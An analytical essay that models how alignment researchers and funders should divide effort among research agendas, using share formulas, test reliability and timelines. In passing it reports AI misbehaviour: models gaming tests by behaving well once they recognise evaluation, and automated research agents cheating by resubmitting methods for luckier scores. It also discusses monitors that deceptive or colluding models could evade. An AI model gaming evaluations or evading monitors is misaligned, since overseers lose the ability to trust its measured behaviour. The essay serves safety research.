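A planner dividing alignment researchers among approaches would need the same facts as Kitcher's planner of chemists, and some that the chemists could take for granted. She would have to know which approaches exist, who works on each, how likely each is to succeed, which would fail together, and how much another researcher would add to each. She would also have to know what resources it would take to test an approach or move to another, how far to trust the tests, and how much time is left. Rough figures exist for the number of researchers and the time left. For most of the rest there are only opinions, which few people have written down as numbers.

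### Approaches, people and money

Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* sorts the field into about 70 research agendas. The reviewers group work by method, by aim or by who leads it, and one person or paper can appear under several headings. Many agendas aren't rivals in Kitcher's sense, since a company can train a model on people's judgments of its answers, monitor its reasoning and limit what it can do at the same time. Others only measure how dangerous a system is. The review tends to miss early, unpublished work. The number of distinct approaches could therefore be well below 70 or, if unpublished ideas count, above it.

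For many agendas the review estimates the number of full-time equivalents, a measure that counts two half-time researchers as one.

| Agenda | Aim | Full-time equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative alignment | Improve a model's behavior by further training on its outputs | over 500 |
| Reverse engineering | Work out the algorithms inside a model | 100–200 |
| Sparse coding | Break a model's internal activity into understandable features | 50–100 |
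| Chain-of-thought monitoring | Read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehavior | 10–100 |
| Control | Get useful work safely from a model that may be trying to subvert its developers | 5–50 |
| Weak-to-strong generalization | Use weaker models to supervise stronger ones | 2–20 |
| Scientist AI | Build a system that predicts but doesn't act | 1–10 |

The reviewers spent only about two hours on each agenda, and in the last four rows the top of the range is ten times the bottom. That width matters a lot to a planner because, under the exponential success function used earlier with k = 0.1, the next researcher would add about 90 times as much to an agenda with five people as to an equally promising one with 50.

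Estimates of the field's total size are hardly more certain. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates that about 600 full-time equivalents work on technical AI safety, up from 300 in 2022, and another 500 on non-technical work. Arb Research estimates more than 500 for iterative alignment alone, so the two sources must define the field differently, probably in whether they include ordinary training teams at AI companies. *Safety Research & Resources*, a web compilation, credits the careers organization 80,000 Hours with an estimate of "several thousand people" working on major AI risks.

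Money is harder to trace. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* was meant to show funders how much each agenda had received, but describes this as hard to do. The 2025 edition doesn't collect public funding figures. Longterm Wiki, another compilation, puts philanthropic funding at $110 million to $130 million in 2024, but that excludes what companies spend on their own teams and their computing, which may matter more than salaries. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a company and assumes that it gives 5 percent of its computing to safety research. Outsiders would struggle to check this figure, because safety research can be hard to distinguish from research that makes models more capable.

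### Odds and shared assumptions

Arb Research lists arguments for and against many agendas but doesn't give their chances of success. Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* doesn't give them either. The company asked members of its alignment team to describe open problems they thought important, then sorted the answers into categories. It could also have asked them to estimate the chances of success.

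The closest thing to a measure of how much experts disagree covers the whole problem rather than individual approaches. Arb Research found that the leaders of five large AI companies had put the probability of an AI catastrophe at anywhere from about zero to 25 percent. People who disagree that much about the danger will probably disagree about the remedies too. Suppose some experts think two approaches are equally promising and others favor one by ten to one. For a workforce that would succeed 95 percent of the time on a workable approach, the earlier share formula assigns half the researchers to each approach under the first view, and about 12 percent to the less favored approach under the second.

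Some of this disagreement may be about what future systems will be like. Arb Research classifies agendas by the case they are meant for. In the optimistic case, a model's written reasoning is an accurate record of what it is doing. In the worst case, systems seek power and can deceive people without having practiced. Two experts could agree about how well chain-of-thought monitoring would work in each case and still give it very different odds of success because they disagree about which case is likely. A survey should therefore ask about each case separately.

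The same list is a starting point for finding shared assumptions. Iterative alignment, by far the largest agenda, assumes among other things that a model will find it hard to deceive people on its first attempt, and that training for the behavior people want will also prevent the behavior they don't want. If the first assumption is false, many behavioral tests also become unreliable.

Research results share methods and assumptions, and the people judging them share biases. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) considers how these links affect a final judgment of safety. A developer who treats the results as independent can become far too confident, even if every result is correct.

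Researchers can measure correlated failure for some tools. They could run two monitors on the same examples of misbehavior and count what both miss. If each misses 10 percent and the misses are independent, both miss 1 percent. If each misses 10 percent but 6 percent of the examples get past both, adding the second monitor reduces the misses only from 10 percent to 6. Anthropic warns that failures may cluster in the episodes where a system behaves maliciously, because the system may be deceiving the monitor or colluding with it. Nobody can run such a count for whole research approaches, so a planner would have to rely on experts' judgment of how well one approach would work if another had failed.

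### Adding people and moving them

As in other fields, past staffing and results are too sparse to estimate a success function. Gan shows how much an estimate of the return depends on prior beliefs. In the model, a company moves computing from customers to safety research, and customers lose 11.5 percent of the services they would have received during a period of rapid AI progress. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 percent to 51 percent, or from 25 percent to 14 percent, depending on the initial estimate of risk. Gan presents these figures as a scenario built on judgments of risk, not as estimates, and they concern computing, which may not have the same returns as researchers.

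Evidence on switching costs is also indirect. Longterm Wiki reports that training programs spend between $5,000 and $40,000 per person who moves into AI safety from another career, which excludes the salary and work that person gives up. Moving between similar agendas is probably easier. Arb Research lists Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, under at least four agendas that involve looking inside models. Moving from that work to mathematical theory might take years. The gap between a researcher's last paper on one agenda and first paper on the next could give a rough measure of switching costs, though it would miss people who tried to switch and gave up.

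### Why a success today is weak evidence

In a bandit problem, whoever tries an approach sees its payoff. Alignment researchers have to rely on indirect evidence because, as Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute point out, nobody can safely put an advanced system in a position to do serious harm and watch what it does. Researchers instead use honesty tests, readings of a model's internal activity, and experiments on weaker models, then judge how far the results carry over to that situation. Later experiments usually expose a bad judgment of this kind in physics, but an AI developer may discover the mistake only after releasing a dangerous system.

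A method may pass a test on today's models because they are too weak to defeat it. Suppose a method has a 30 percent chance of working on much stronger systems, and methods that will work on those systems pass today's test 90 percent of the time. The chance that a method which passes will work on stronger systems then depends on what share of the methods that will fail there also pass today.

| Share of eventual failures that pass today | Chance that the method works, after a pass | Chance that it works, after a fail |
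|---|---|---|
| 10% | 79% | 5% |
| 40% | 49% | 7% |
| 60% | 39% | 10% |
| 80% | 33% | 18% |

In the bottom row, a success raises the estimate only from 30 to 33 percent. Researchers still learn quite a lot from a failure, as long as methods that work on strong systems usually work on weak ones. That won't always be true. A method that relies on a model explaining itself, or on two models debating each other, may need more capable models than today's, so researchers who dropped it after an early failure could be abandoning a method that would later work.

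More tests of the same kind don't solve the problem. Suppose 60 percent of the methods that will eventually fail behave just like good ones on every current model, and that enough testing exposes all the others. Even after unlimited testing, a method that began with a 30 percent chance of working would have at most a 42 percent chance. More trials reduce the effect of chance, but they can't reveal a weakness that doesn't show up in any current model. The ulcer researchers had the same problem with Palmer's stain.

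This changes what a bandit model recommends. In the earlier example, a known approach yields 0.6 per round and an untried one has a 0.2 chance of yielding 1 and otherwise yields nothing. Suppose now that researchers don't learn the payoffs until the work is over. They see only a test, which good approaches always pass and worthless ones pass with probability f. If they adopt the new approach after a pass, they gain 0.4 per round when it is good and lose 0.6 when it isn't. On average, the test is therefore worth

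0.2 × 0.4 − 0.8 × f × 0.6 = 0.08 − 0.48f

in each later round. With a perfect test this is 0.08, as before. When f is 0.1, it drops to 0.032, and researchers need at least 14 rounds, counting the test itself, instead of seven before the test is worth its cost. If f is more than one in six, they should stay with the known approach even after a pass. The test is then worthless, whatever the horizon.

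The Gittins index gives a poorly understood approach a bonus for uncertainty only if some available trial can reveal the approach's value. A planner therefore has to know both whether an alignment approach is poorly understood and whether a feasible test would change anybody's mind about it.

Researchers can study some of the difficulty in advance through experiments on weak-to-strong generalization. In these experiments, a weak model supervises a stronger one, and the experimenters, who have the correct answers, can check whether the stronger model merely copies its supervisor's mistakes. Anthropic mentions work in which GPT-2 supervised GPT-4, a much more capable model. The setup resembles people supervising systems more capable than themselves only if the stronger model fails in the ways that future systems would.

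### What automated researchers change

Testing an idea now takes far fewer resources for one kind of alignment problem. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to search for training methods that reduce ten known failures, including deception, flattery of the user, and leaking private information. An agent proposes a method, trains a small model with it for about half an hour on one chip, receives a score on several public tests, and tries again. Five agents work on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours and can read one another's results. A separate program rejects methods that make the model noticeably worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

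The best methods reduced all ten failures, including on a test the agents never saw. For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures, and spent up to eight hours on each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers received $150 an hour. Five agents working for 6.4 hours would cost about $130, not counting the computing used for training.

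Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct contest, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a score. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and left the model's other abilities intact, so the human ideas were easy to beat there. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts. If 150 methods were equally good and differed only through noise in the scoring, the highest-scoring one would still appear about 2.6 standard deviations better than it was.

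A success function can be measured when research takes few resources and can be repeated. Chen and colleagues ran 30 searches that began from a human idea and 30 that didn't, and plotted the best score against the number of methods tried. The two groups did about equally well. In a comparison on flattery, agents that could see one another's results closed 23 percent of the gap to perfect behavior, and agents that couldn't closed 17 percent. One run of each kind is too little to show that sharing helped, but repeating the comparison would be easy.

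Counting attempts overstates how many different approaches were tried. The agents trained the model on its own non-flattering answers in 98 percent of their methods against flattery, and used one family of techniques in 95 percent of their methods against power seeking. When Chen and colleagues accepted only methods that another model judged novel, the winning methods scored at least as well as before. In longer simulated conversations, however, the novel method did much better on power seeking and worse on flattery.

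The study also provides a little evidence about how well success carries over to larger models. On all ten failures, the reported method kept its benefit on a model between 1.8 and 4.7 times as large. Ten successes out of ten are still compatible with methods failing to carry over up to 26 percent of the time. A method with a 95 percent chance of keeping its benefit through each such increase in size would have only a 77 percent chance of keeping it through five. The larger models also had no special ability to recognize or defeat a test, which is the change that would worry a developer most.

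Chen and colleagues caution that their results may not extend to research whose success is hard to judge. They didn't check whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks. Some failures have no test yet because nobody has seen them, and others may appear only when a system works on its own for days. They worry that alignment could therefore improve more slowly than capability, for which feedback is easier to get.

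Making attempts easier helps only when somebody can tell the good ones from the bad. In the earlier example, a method has a 30 percent chance of working, and 60 percent of eventual failures pass the test. A hundred attempts produce, on average, 27 sound methods that pass and 42 unsound ones. A thousand attempts produce 270 and 420. The research has become easier, but a developer who picks a method that passed is no more likely to be right.

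When people rather than a test judge the work, the proportion may get even worse. Bowkis and colleagues argue that agents trained to win human approval will make their remaining mistakes where reviewers are least likely to notice them. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, despite fixed scoring rules. In most of those 39, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score.

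### Directions that researchers have dropped

Decisions to abandon an approach show what evidence persuades researchers. In 2025 Lewis Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported negative results for sparse autoencoders and gave research on them lower priority. Sparse autoencoders, the main tool of sparse coding, represent a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large set, in the hope that each feature corresponds to a concept people can understand. According to the title of the team's post, the negative results were on "downstream tasks", meaning practical uses of the features.

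Others judged sparse coding differently. Arb Research lists 44 papers and posts on it from the year to November 2025 and estimates that the equivalent of 50 to 100 people still work on it full time. One of the papers argues that sparse autoencoders are good for steering a model's behavior if researchers select the right features.

The decision is therefore weak evidence that the approach can't work, but good evidence of the standard one well-informed team applied. Requiring practical use on current models is demanding and guards against a team overrating its own tools, but it also favors approaches that become useful early. A researcher who expects sparse coding to matter mainly for future systems that hide their aims would give the same results less weight.

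A collection of such decisions could show how often promising directions last, which would give a starting estimate for new ones. The existing record is too sparse for this. Arb Research says it tracks work that didn't succeed, but its list of inactive efforts has only two entries. Teams usually stop publishing on a subject without explaining why. It would help if they recorded how many people had worked on it, for how long, and which result made them stop.

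### How much time is left

Arb Research also collected company leaders' dates for the full automation of AI research. Leaders at three companies gave mid-2027, March 2028, and 2028 to 2035. A fourth expected AI far beyond human ability by 2030, and a fifth had no stated date. As of October 2026, the dates for automated research are between about nine months and nine years away. Leaders of a few companies racing to build such systems aren't a fair sample, so the range of informed opinion is surely wider.

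How much this uncertainty matters depends on how long a test takes. The example with a perfect test required at least seven rounds. If a round takes a year, the latest of these dates leaves enough time for the test but the earliest does not. If a round takes a month, both do. Disagreement about dates should therefore affect slow research, such as new theory, much more than experiments that finish in weeks.

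The date when AI research is automated also only approximates the end of the horizon a planner needs, which is when new findings can no longer change how developers build their systems. If automated researchers also speed up alignment work, much useful research could come after that date. If developers hand alignment work over to them before they can check it, human findings may stop mattering sooner.

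### A survey that later events could check

Many of the missing numbers are judgments, and somebody could collect them at modest cost. An organizer might recruit five researchers from each of a dozen approaches, together with 20 outsiders, some from other parts of machine learning and some with good records as forecasters. Comparing the odds people give their own approach with the odds everyone else gives it would show how much insiders favor their own work. For each approach, the organizer could ask:

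- If 50 people worked on this for two years, what is the chance that they would produce a method that passes a named test on the strongest model then available? What if there were 25 people, or 100?
- If a particular method passes that test today, what is the chance that it will pass, unchanged, on the next generation of models?
- Which of six listed assumptions does the approach need, and what would its chances be if each were false?
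- How many months would you need to become productive on it?

Everyone would also give the dates by which they see a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance that new alignment findings will come too late. Asking about assumptions rather than about each pair of approaches keeps the survey short, since a dozen approaches form 66 pairs and few people would answer that many questions. Respondents should answer alone first, because early opinions could otherwise start a cascade. They could then read one another's reasons and revise their answers, and the organizer should keep both sets.

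The question about the next generation of models would have an answer within a year or two. The organizer could then score each forecast by the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, which is 1 if the method worked and 0 if it failed. Lower scores are better. Someone who gave an 80 percent chance of success to a method that failed would score 0.64, and someone who gave it 40 percent would score 0.16. The organizer could give more weight to the better forecasters on questions nobody can check yet. However, skill at predicting the next generation of models may not extend to systems far beyond it.

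The staffing question is harder to check because each approach will be tried with only one number of people. On problems with a clear score, the organizer could run teams of two, five and ten automated researchers and compare their results with the experts' predictions.

A smaller trial could begin at once with material from the study by Chen and colleagues, in which each agent had to describe its method in a short paper before anyone saw the result and could not change the description afterward. An organizer could show experts 100 pairs of these descriptions and ask which method in each pair scored higher. Someone guessing would get 60 or more right about 3 percent of the time. If experienced researchers could not do better than guessing on problems with clear scores, a planner would have little reason to trust the odds they gave for approaches that nobody can score.

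## How much alignment effort the models support for unproven directions

In AI alignment, the plan that looks best is roughly what AI companies already do. They train a model on judgments of its answers, test how it behaves, and correct the faults they find. Arb Research counts more people on this work than on any other agenda. Company plans differ in emphasis. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah and colleagues (2025) recommend research for a leading AI company to invest in. They treat automated research as a way to speed up alignment work, but describe it as OpenAI's focus.

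An unproven direction has little evidence for or against it, but it need not be new. For example, researchers proposed in 2018 that two AI systems could debate each other in front of a human judge, but nobody seems to have built this into a leading general-purpose model. Scientist AI is also unproven. Sparse autoencoders are a borderline case because researchers disagree about how to interpret the tests of them.

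### What the share formula gives

When at most one of two approaches can work, the earlier formula gives the weaker one a share of 1/2 − ln(r)/(2kN), where r is the favorite's odds divided by the weaker approach's odds and kN is the total effort times its productivity. The table shows this best share. It also shows how many percentage points the split adds to the chance of success over putting everybody on the favorite, assuming the favorite has a 0.6 chance of being workable.

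| kN | Share when r = 2 | Gain | Share when r = 10 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 0.6 | 0% | 0 |
| 3 | 38% | 14.1 | 12% | 0.5 |
| 10 | 47% | 29.4 | 38% | 5.7 |

Nobody knows which row or column describes alignment research. Suppose kN is 3, and a planner thinks r is equally likely to be 2 or 10. She should average the weaker approach's two possible chances, 0.3 and 0.06, to get 0.18, and give that approach 30 percent of the effort. This lowers the chance of success by at most 1.3 percentage points compared with knowing the true odds. With the same average odds, the weaker approach's share would be zero if kN were 1 and 44 percent if kN were 10. In this example, not knowing how much the field can accomplish is a bigger problem than disagreeing about the odds.

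The right share also depends on how one counts directions. Suppose there are ten unproven directions with a 0.03 chance each, instead of one with a 0.3 chance. When kN is 3, the ten together should get practically nothing, compared with 38 percent for the single direction. When kN is 10, they should get 64 percent, compared with 47. The models therefore don't support a fixed percentage for unproven work, even if everybody agrees on the total chance that some of it will succeed.

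### Shared assumptions and the time left

Unproven directions deserve more effort when the main plan's techniques are likely to fail together. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, checked seven techniques against seven conditions that could defeat them, such as AI systems colluding or pretending to share their developers' aims. They found that the techniques easiest to add to current systems have almost the same weaknesses. Training on human ratings, training on AI ratings, and weak-to-strong generalization are all vulnerable to the same five conditions, and the last two also share a sixth.

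Dung and Mai conclude that researchers should often prefer a technique with different weaknesses to a more reliable one with the same weaknesses as the other techniques. For example, suppose the main plan has a 40 percent chance of failing. Adding a technique that works 20 percent of the time overall, but only 5 percent of the time when the main plan fails, reduces the chance of total failure by two percentage points. Adding one that works 10 percent of the time, independently of the main plan, reduces it by four.

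The article's ratings are tentative, and its table and text don't fully agree. One technique it rates is iterated amplification, in which a person splits hard tasks among weaker AI systems and uses the results to train a stronger one. The table marks this technique as not especially vulnerable to deception or collusion, but the text says it may be prone to both. A funder shouldn't treat the number of ticks in the table as a measure of how much insurance a technique provides.

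An unproven direction is poor insurance if it relies on the same doubtful assumption as everything else. In Dung and Mai's table, every technique except Scientist AI relies on good behavior in training carrying over safely to new situations. The planner might do better to study when it carries over, although that is also work on the main plan.

An unproven direction also has no value as insurance if nobody would use the technique it produces. Dung and Mai expect Scientist AI and iterated amplification to have a high "safety tax", meaning that a developer would lose performance or money by adopting them. They think private companies would probably refuse to accept that loss, and that a well-funded public program might be better placed to develop these techniques.

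Less time lowers the value of learning, because a result can change fewer later decisions. It doesn't lower the value of insurance in the same way. If the main plan rests on a false assumption, a working alternative is as valuable next year as in ten years. But the alternative has to be ready, and a field with less time can prepare fewer alternatives. A short horizon therefore counts against slow theoretical work whose main benefit is to guide later research, and much less against an independent method that is close to usable.

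Shah and colleagues argue for leaving some problems for later even if there is time to work on them now, because research on future problems may produce safeguards that turn out to be infeasible, disproportionate or unnecessary. They expect to foresee the deferred risks early enough to respond, as long as safety research speeds up along with AI. This argument is good if capabilities improve smoothly. But if capabilities jump, a method that takes three years to develop would have to be ready before anyone could show that it was needed.

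### Tests, thresholds and automated work

Unreliable tests weaken the case for trying an unproven direction to learn about it, as the earlier bandit example showed. But they make the main plan's good record less convincing, which strengthens the case for a hedge.

Suppose two approaches are equally likely to work, only one of them can, and kN is 3. The main approach then passes a test that 90 percent of sound approaches pass. If only 10 percent of unsound approaches pass, the main approach becomes nine times as likely to work as the other, and the other should get 13 percent of the researchers. If 80 percent of unsound approaches pass, the main approach is only slightly more likely to work, and the other should get 48 percent.

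Anthropic had this kind of problem with Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose rate of misaligned behavior on the company's existing alignment tests unexpectedly fell to 0 percent. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda et al., 2025) explains that the model had become much better at recognizing tests and behaved well in order to pass them. When Anthropic's researchers partly suppressed the internal signal associated with this recognition, the rate rose to about 8 percent. Anyone who had accepted the first result would have overestimated how well the main plan was working.

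Thresholds favor concentrating researchers on fewer directions. If each direction needs six people, sixty researchers can staff ten directions, but would waste their time if they spread over thirty. Once the main plan has plenty of people, as iterative alignment does, thresholds instead favor moving some of them to other directions. Losing a team of six would probably slow iterative alignment only a little, and the team could give an unproven direction the people it needs.

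Automated research can raise kN, and in the table a higher kN means a larger share for the weaker approach. That share can rise even if automation helps only the favorite, as it may when progress on the favorite is easy to score and progress on the alternatives isn't, because the favorite then needs fewer people to achieve most of what it can. With ten researchers, k at 0.3 for both approaches, and the favorite twice as likely to work, tripling only the favorite's k raises the best share for the weaker approach from 38 to 60 percent.

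This holds only if the automated work raises the favorite's chance of success, which it may not do when developers can't tell sound methods from unsound ones. In a field with very little time or talent, everybody should still work on the favorite after its productivity has tripled.

### Arguments for spreading out

Krakovna (2017), in *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research*, argues that a line of research is worthwhile if it helps cover the range of reasonable assumptions. Her main example of such an assumption is that future AI will resemble today's systems. Researchers who accept it tend to run experiments on current models, and those who don't tend to work on theory. She defends the controversial research of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a theoretical group, because it combined assumptions that no other group was exploring.

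She considered several assumptions neglected, including that advanced AI will consist of many separately trained parts and that it will use less popular learning algorithms. She explains which gaps to look for but not how many people should work on each. Her argument also depends on the assumptions being "reasonable", since covering one with almost no chance of being true would take people away from better work.

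*Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports the views of about 125 alignment researchers. They generally did not think that the field was on track to solve alignment or that existing agendas covered the plausible approaches well. They were most enthusiastic about interpretability and evaluating models, and least enthusiastic about theory. Berg and colleagues suspect that the popular areas are a local optimum, where researchers can make visible progress without getting closer to a solution.

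The respondents volunteered, mostly through posts on one website, and AE Studio, which ran the survey, has a program for neglected approaches. The first finding also fits two explanations that support opposite responses. A field may be off track because its approaches are wrong, which is a reason to spread out, or because it has too few people and too little time for any approach, which means a low kN in the share formula and is a reason to concentrate. The argument for spreading out therefore depends mostly on the finding about coverage.

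AE Studio had hoped that brain-computer interfaces would make people intelligent enough to solve alignment, but it began working on alignment directly after deciding that the interfaces would probably arrive too late. It now provides engineers, management and computing power to researchers with overlooked ideas, to find out quickly which ideas work. Shallow Review's *The "Neglected Approaches" Approach* estimates that the program has the equivalent of 15 full-time workers.

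AE Studio argues that pursuing many ideas, each with a small chance of success, makes it much more likely that one will succeed. The calculation with ten long shots supports this only for a field with enough people and time to pursue them properly. The company also looks for methods that make a model more capable as well as better aligned. This avoids the safety tax but excludes methods that would work only with some loss of performance, and those are the methods in which Dung and Mai found the least familiar weaknesses. *What just happened?*, a critique of practically minded alignment research, argues that such work has already helped the leading companies advance AI capabilities. If so, a failed attempt at alignment could do harm, and the planner would have to subtract that harm from the benefit of trying.

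In *The Field of AI Alignment*, Wentworth (2024) compares most alignment researchers to a drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because he can see there. He imagines two newcomers, Alice and Bob. Alice spends months on a hard problem, correctly realizes that she is getting nowhere, and leaves it. Bob takes an easier problem and soon has results, so he continues and funders keep supporting him.

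A field can end up concentrated on easy problems even if nobody prefers them, because researchers need results to continue. Suppose 100 people start on a hard problem and 100 on an easy one, and each year 10 percent of those on the hard problem and 70 percent of those on the easy one have enough results to continue. After two years, one person remains on the hard problem and 49 on the easy one, however valuable either problem is. Wentworth thinks that researchers also avoid problems they see no way to begin, and that company leaders have a reason to adopt whichever view of safety lets them keep racing.

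Wentworth assumes that most of the field works on the wrong things, but concedes that the easy problems could be the right ones. A later reviewer of the post thinks they often are, and describes much of the supposed streetlighting as correctly prioritizing problems that people can make progress on. The dispute is about whether results on easy problems carry over to hard ones, which can't be settled with a model of selection.

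By 2026, some writers on AI safety funding were making a different case for variety. They argued that the main danger was funding bad work when money was scarce, but that as much more money arrives, the greater danger is missing good work that doesn't fit the usual criteria. More money raises kN if funders can use it to add researchers, but has much less effect if they can't find enough capable people.

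### Arguments for concentrating

Some researchers rightly object to the comparison with an investment portfolio. Investors diversify to reduce risk, and often accept a lower average return in exchange, but people who want to prevent a catastrophe should choose whatever lowers its probability most. This doesn't refute Kitcher's argument, in which spreading out helps because the next person adds more to the second approach than to a crowded first one. The objection is stronger if alignment is still so small a field that each new person makes her colleagues more productive.

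Alignment work may also be useful only once it is mature. If a half-developed method gives no protection, six half-developed methods are less useful than one finished method. A direction that needs decades of sequential work would also miss a near deadline, no matter how many other directions researchers pursued in parallel.

Differences in skill give researchers another reason to stay with the approach they know. In the earlier example with ten researchers, a seventh person on the favorite adds 2.6 percentage points to the chance of success, while a fourth person on the weaker approach adds 3.2. But a researcher who is only a third as productive on the weaker approach would add 1.2 there, so she should stay with the favorite. Newcomers lose less by choosing an unproven direction, since they haven't yet built up skills in another.

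Researchers may also converge because the evidence favors one direction. Wentworth said in an interview that he, Scott Garrabrant and Paul Christiano came from very different starting points and ended up working on nearly the same problem. Such convergence is useful evidence if the researchers reached it independently. It is weaker evidence when newcomers have learned from the same few mentors, because they may have picked up the mentors' assumptions along with the skills.

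Nanda and colleagues announced in 2025 that their interpretability team at Google DeepMind had stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer neural networks. The team now chooses safety problems that suit its skills and measures progress with *proxy tasks*, concrete tests meant to track the real goal. They call on more researchers to do the same. They don't claim anyone should abandon the more ambitious work, and they can't rule out that it would succeed with more time.

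Their experience with sparse autoencoders is part of the reason. For about six months after an influential early result, they improved the tool on technical measures of how accurately and simply it described a model's activity, but learned little about whether it gave them the understanding they wanted. They learned far more by testing specific predictions. For instance, they expected detectors built with the tool to cope better with unfamiliar data, but the detectors generally didn't.

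This is good evidence for testing an approach early, popular or not. It is weaker evidence for moving everyone to practical problems, since some questions have no good proxy task yet. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review that broadly supports such a move, warns that the harder researchers optimize for a proxy, the more likely the proxy is to drift from the real goal.

In a discussion of the announcement, one commenter objected that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world. Asking researchers to explain in advance how their work will help might steer them away from fundamental discoveries. Another replied that nearly all progress comes from modest improvements, which could make AI much safer even if nothing ever solves alignment. If modest reductions in risk add up, there is a strong case for giving the practical approach most of the field's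 effort. But more practical projects would not help if only a deep theory of intelligence would be enough, because they all lack one.

### What happened at Refine

In August 2022 the AI safety company Conjecture began Refine, a three-month incubator run by Adam Shimi for people who might develop research agendas radically different from existing ones. Most training programs paired newcomers with established researchers, but Refine offered general feedback to avoid passing on the assumptions of any one agenda.

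Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* reports that the first cohort scored zero out of five on the program's own target. Two participants were pursuing their own ideas, but these were not radically different from established ones. One was still developing an agenda, one had found an opportunity to help the field grow, and one wanted more training first. The participants published about 25 posts between them, and all said they would highly recommend the program.

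Shimi blamed the execution. He had advertised mainly on websites and in online groups connected with effective altruism and the rationalist community, so the applicants were alike in many ways, and he had no chance of recruiting, say, a linguist or a sociologist. He also thought he should have selected harder for independence and taught participants about the alignment problem more systematically at the start. In Sakamoto's funding model, a lottery likewise loses much of its benefit when all the newcomers come from existing laboratories.

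Conjecture did not plan a second cohort. Running one properly would have taken more effort, another training program was already expanding this kind of research, and Shimi thought his own team's work on how to approach alignment was more neglected. He had also come to doubt the goal, because training people to find new directions leaves the hardest question, what would solve the problem, to the next generation. He thought this might be right if there was a long time left, but that someone who already had a promising plan should work on that plan.

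Refine is weak evidence against incubators in general. Even if each participant had a 45 percent chance of meeting the target, all five would fail about one time in twenty. Shimi also judged them within weeks of the program's end, which is early to judge a new research agenda. The more useful finding is that a call for unusual ideas doesn't attract unusual people if it goes out through established channels.

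### Ways to protect exploration

A funder can reserve money for unproven directions so they don't have to compete with projects that already have results. The share formula can't set the amount, but the funder can use it to consider what would make the share too large, such as a lack of projects that could be ready in time. The funder also has to define "unproven" strictly, or applicants will relabel ordinary work. Anthropic's published list of research directions is a convenient place to look for projects, since it includes many that the company would like to see pursued but doesn't have the capacity to pursue itself. However, the list will tend to reflect the company's assumptions.

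Krakovna suggested that funders might draw lots among proposals that pass a quality check. Funders could use a lottery to allocate a reserved fund, as long as the check doesn't require evidence of success, which unproven work lacks. There is still little evidence that lotteries lead to better discoveries.

Small staged grants cost less than full support for every direction. A funder could pay two people for six months on each of 20 directions, then six people for another 18 months on each of the best five. This would take 65 person-years, compared with 240 for six people on each of the 20 directions for two years. Staging only helps if the funder can learn something about a direction's promise from six months' work. The Google DeepMind team's first six months with sparse autoencoders would have been a poor basis for that decision, because the researchers were measuring the wrong thing. Each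 grant should therefore specify in advance a result that would change the funder's mind. Slow theoretical work may need a longer first stage.

A separate team helps when the problem is social pressure. Wentworth wants people with roughly the technical skill of a physics postdoc to form a community that is mostly separate from the existing field and values progress on hard problems above quick results. The network models offer some support for this, as long as the isolation is temporary. Complete separation would also suit some directions badly. For example, Dung and Mai think AI companies are best placed to find out whether debate can be added to their current training methods.

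Credit for informative failures addresses Alice's case most directly. She learned why a hard problem was hard but had nothing to show a funder. If she could earn credit by writing up what she tried and why it failed, fewer people would repeat her attempt, and she would risk less by choosing the problem. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) recommends stating bluntly the conditions under which every result holds. This is even more important for failures, because readers may mistake the failure of one attempt for the failure of the whole approach.

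The amount of credit for a failed attempt should depend on how good the test was. Suppose an approach has a 20 percent chance of being sound. If sound approaches pass a test 90 percent of the time and unsound ones 40 percent, a failure lowers that chance to 4 percent, and the result is worth publishing. If the attempt was so short that sound approaches would have passed only 30 percent of the time and unsound ones 10 percent, a failure lowers the chance only to 16 percent. A funder who rewarded both failures equally would be paying for attempts too short to teach much.
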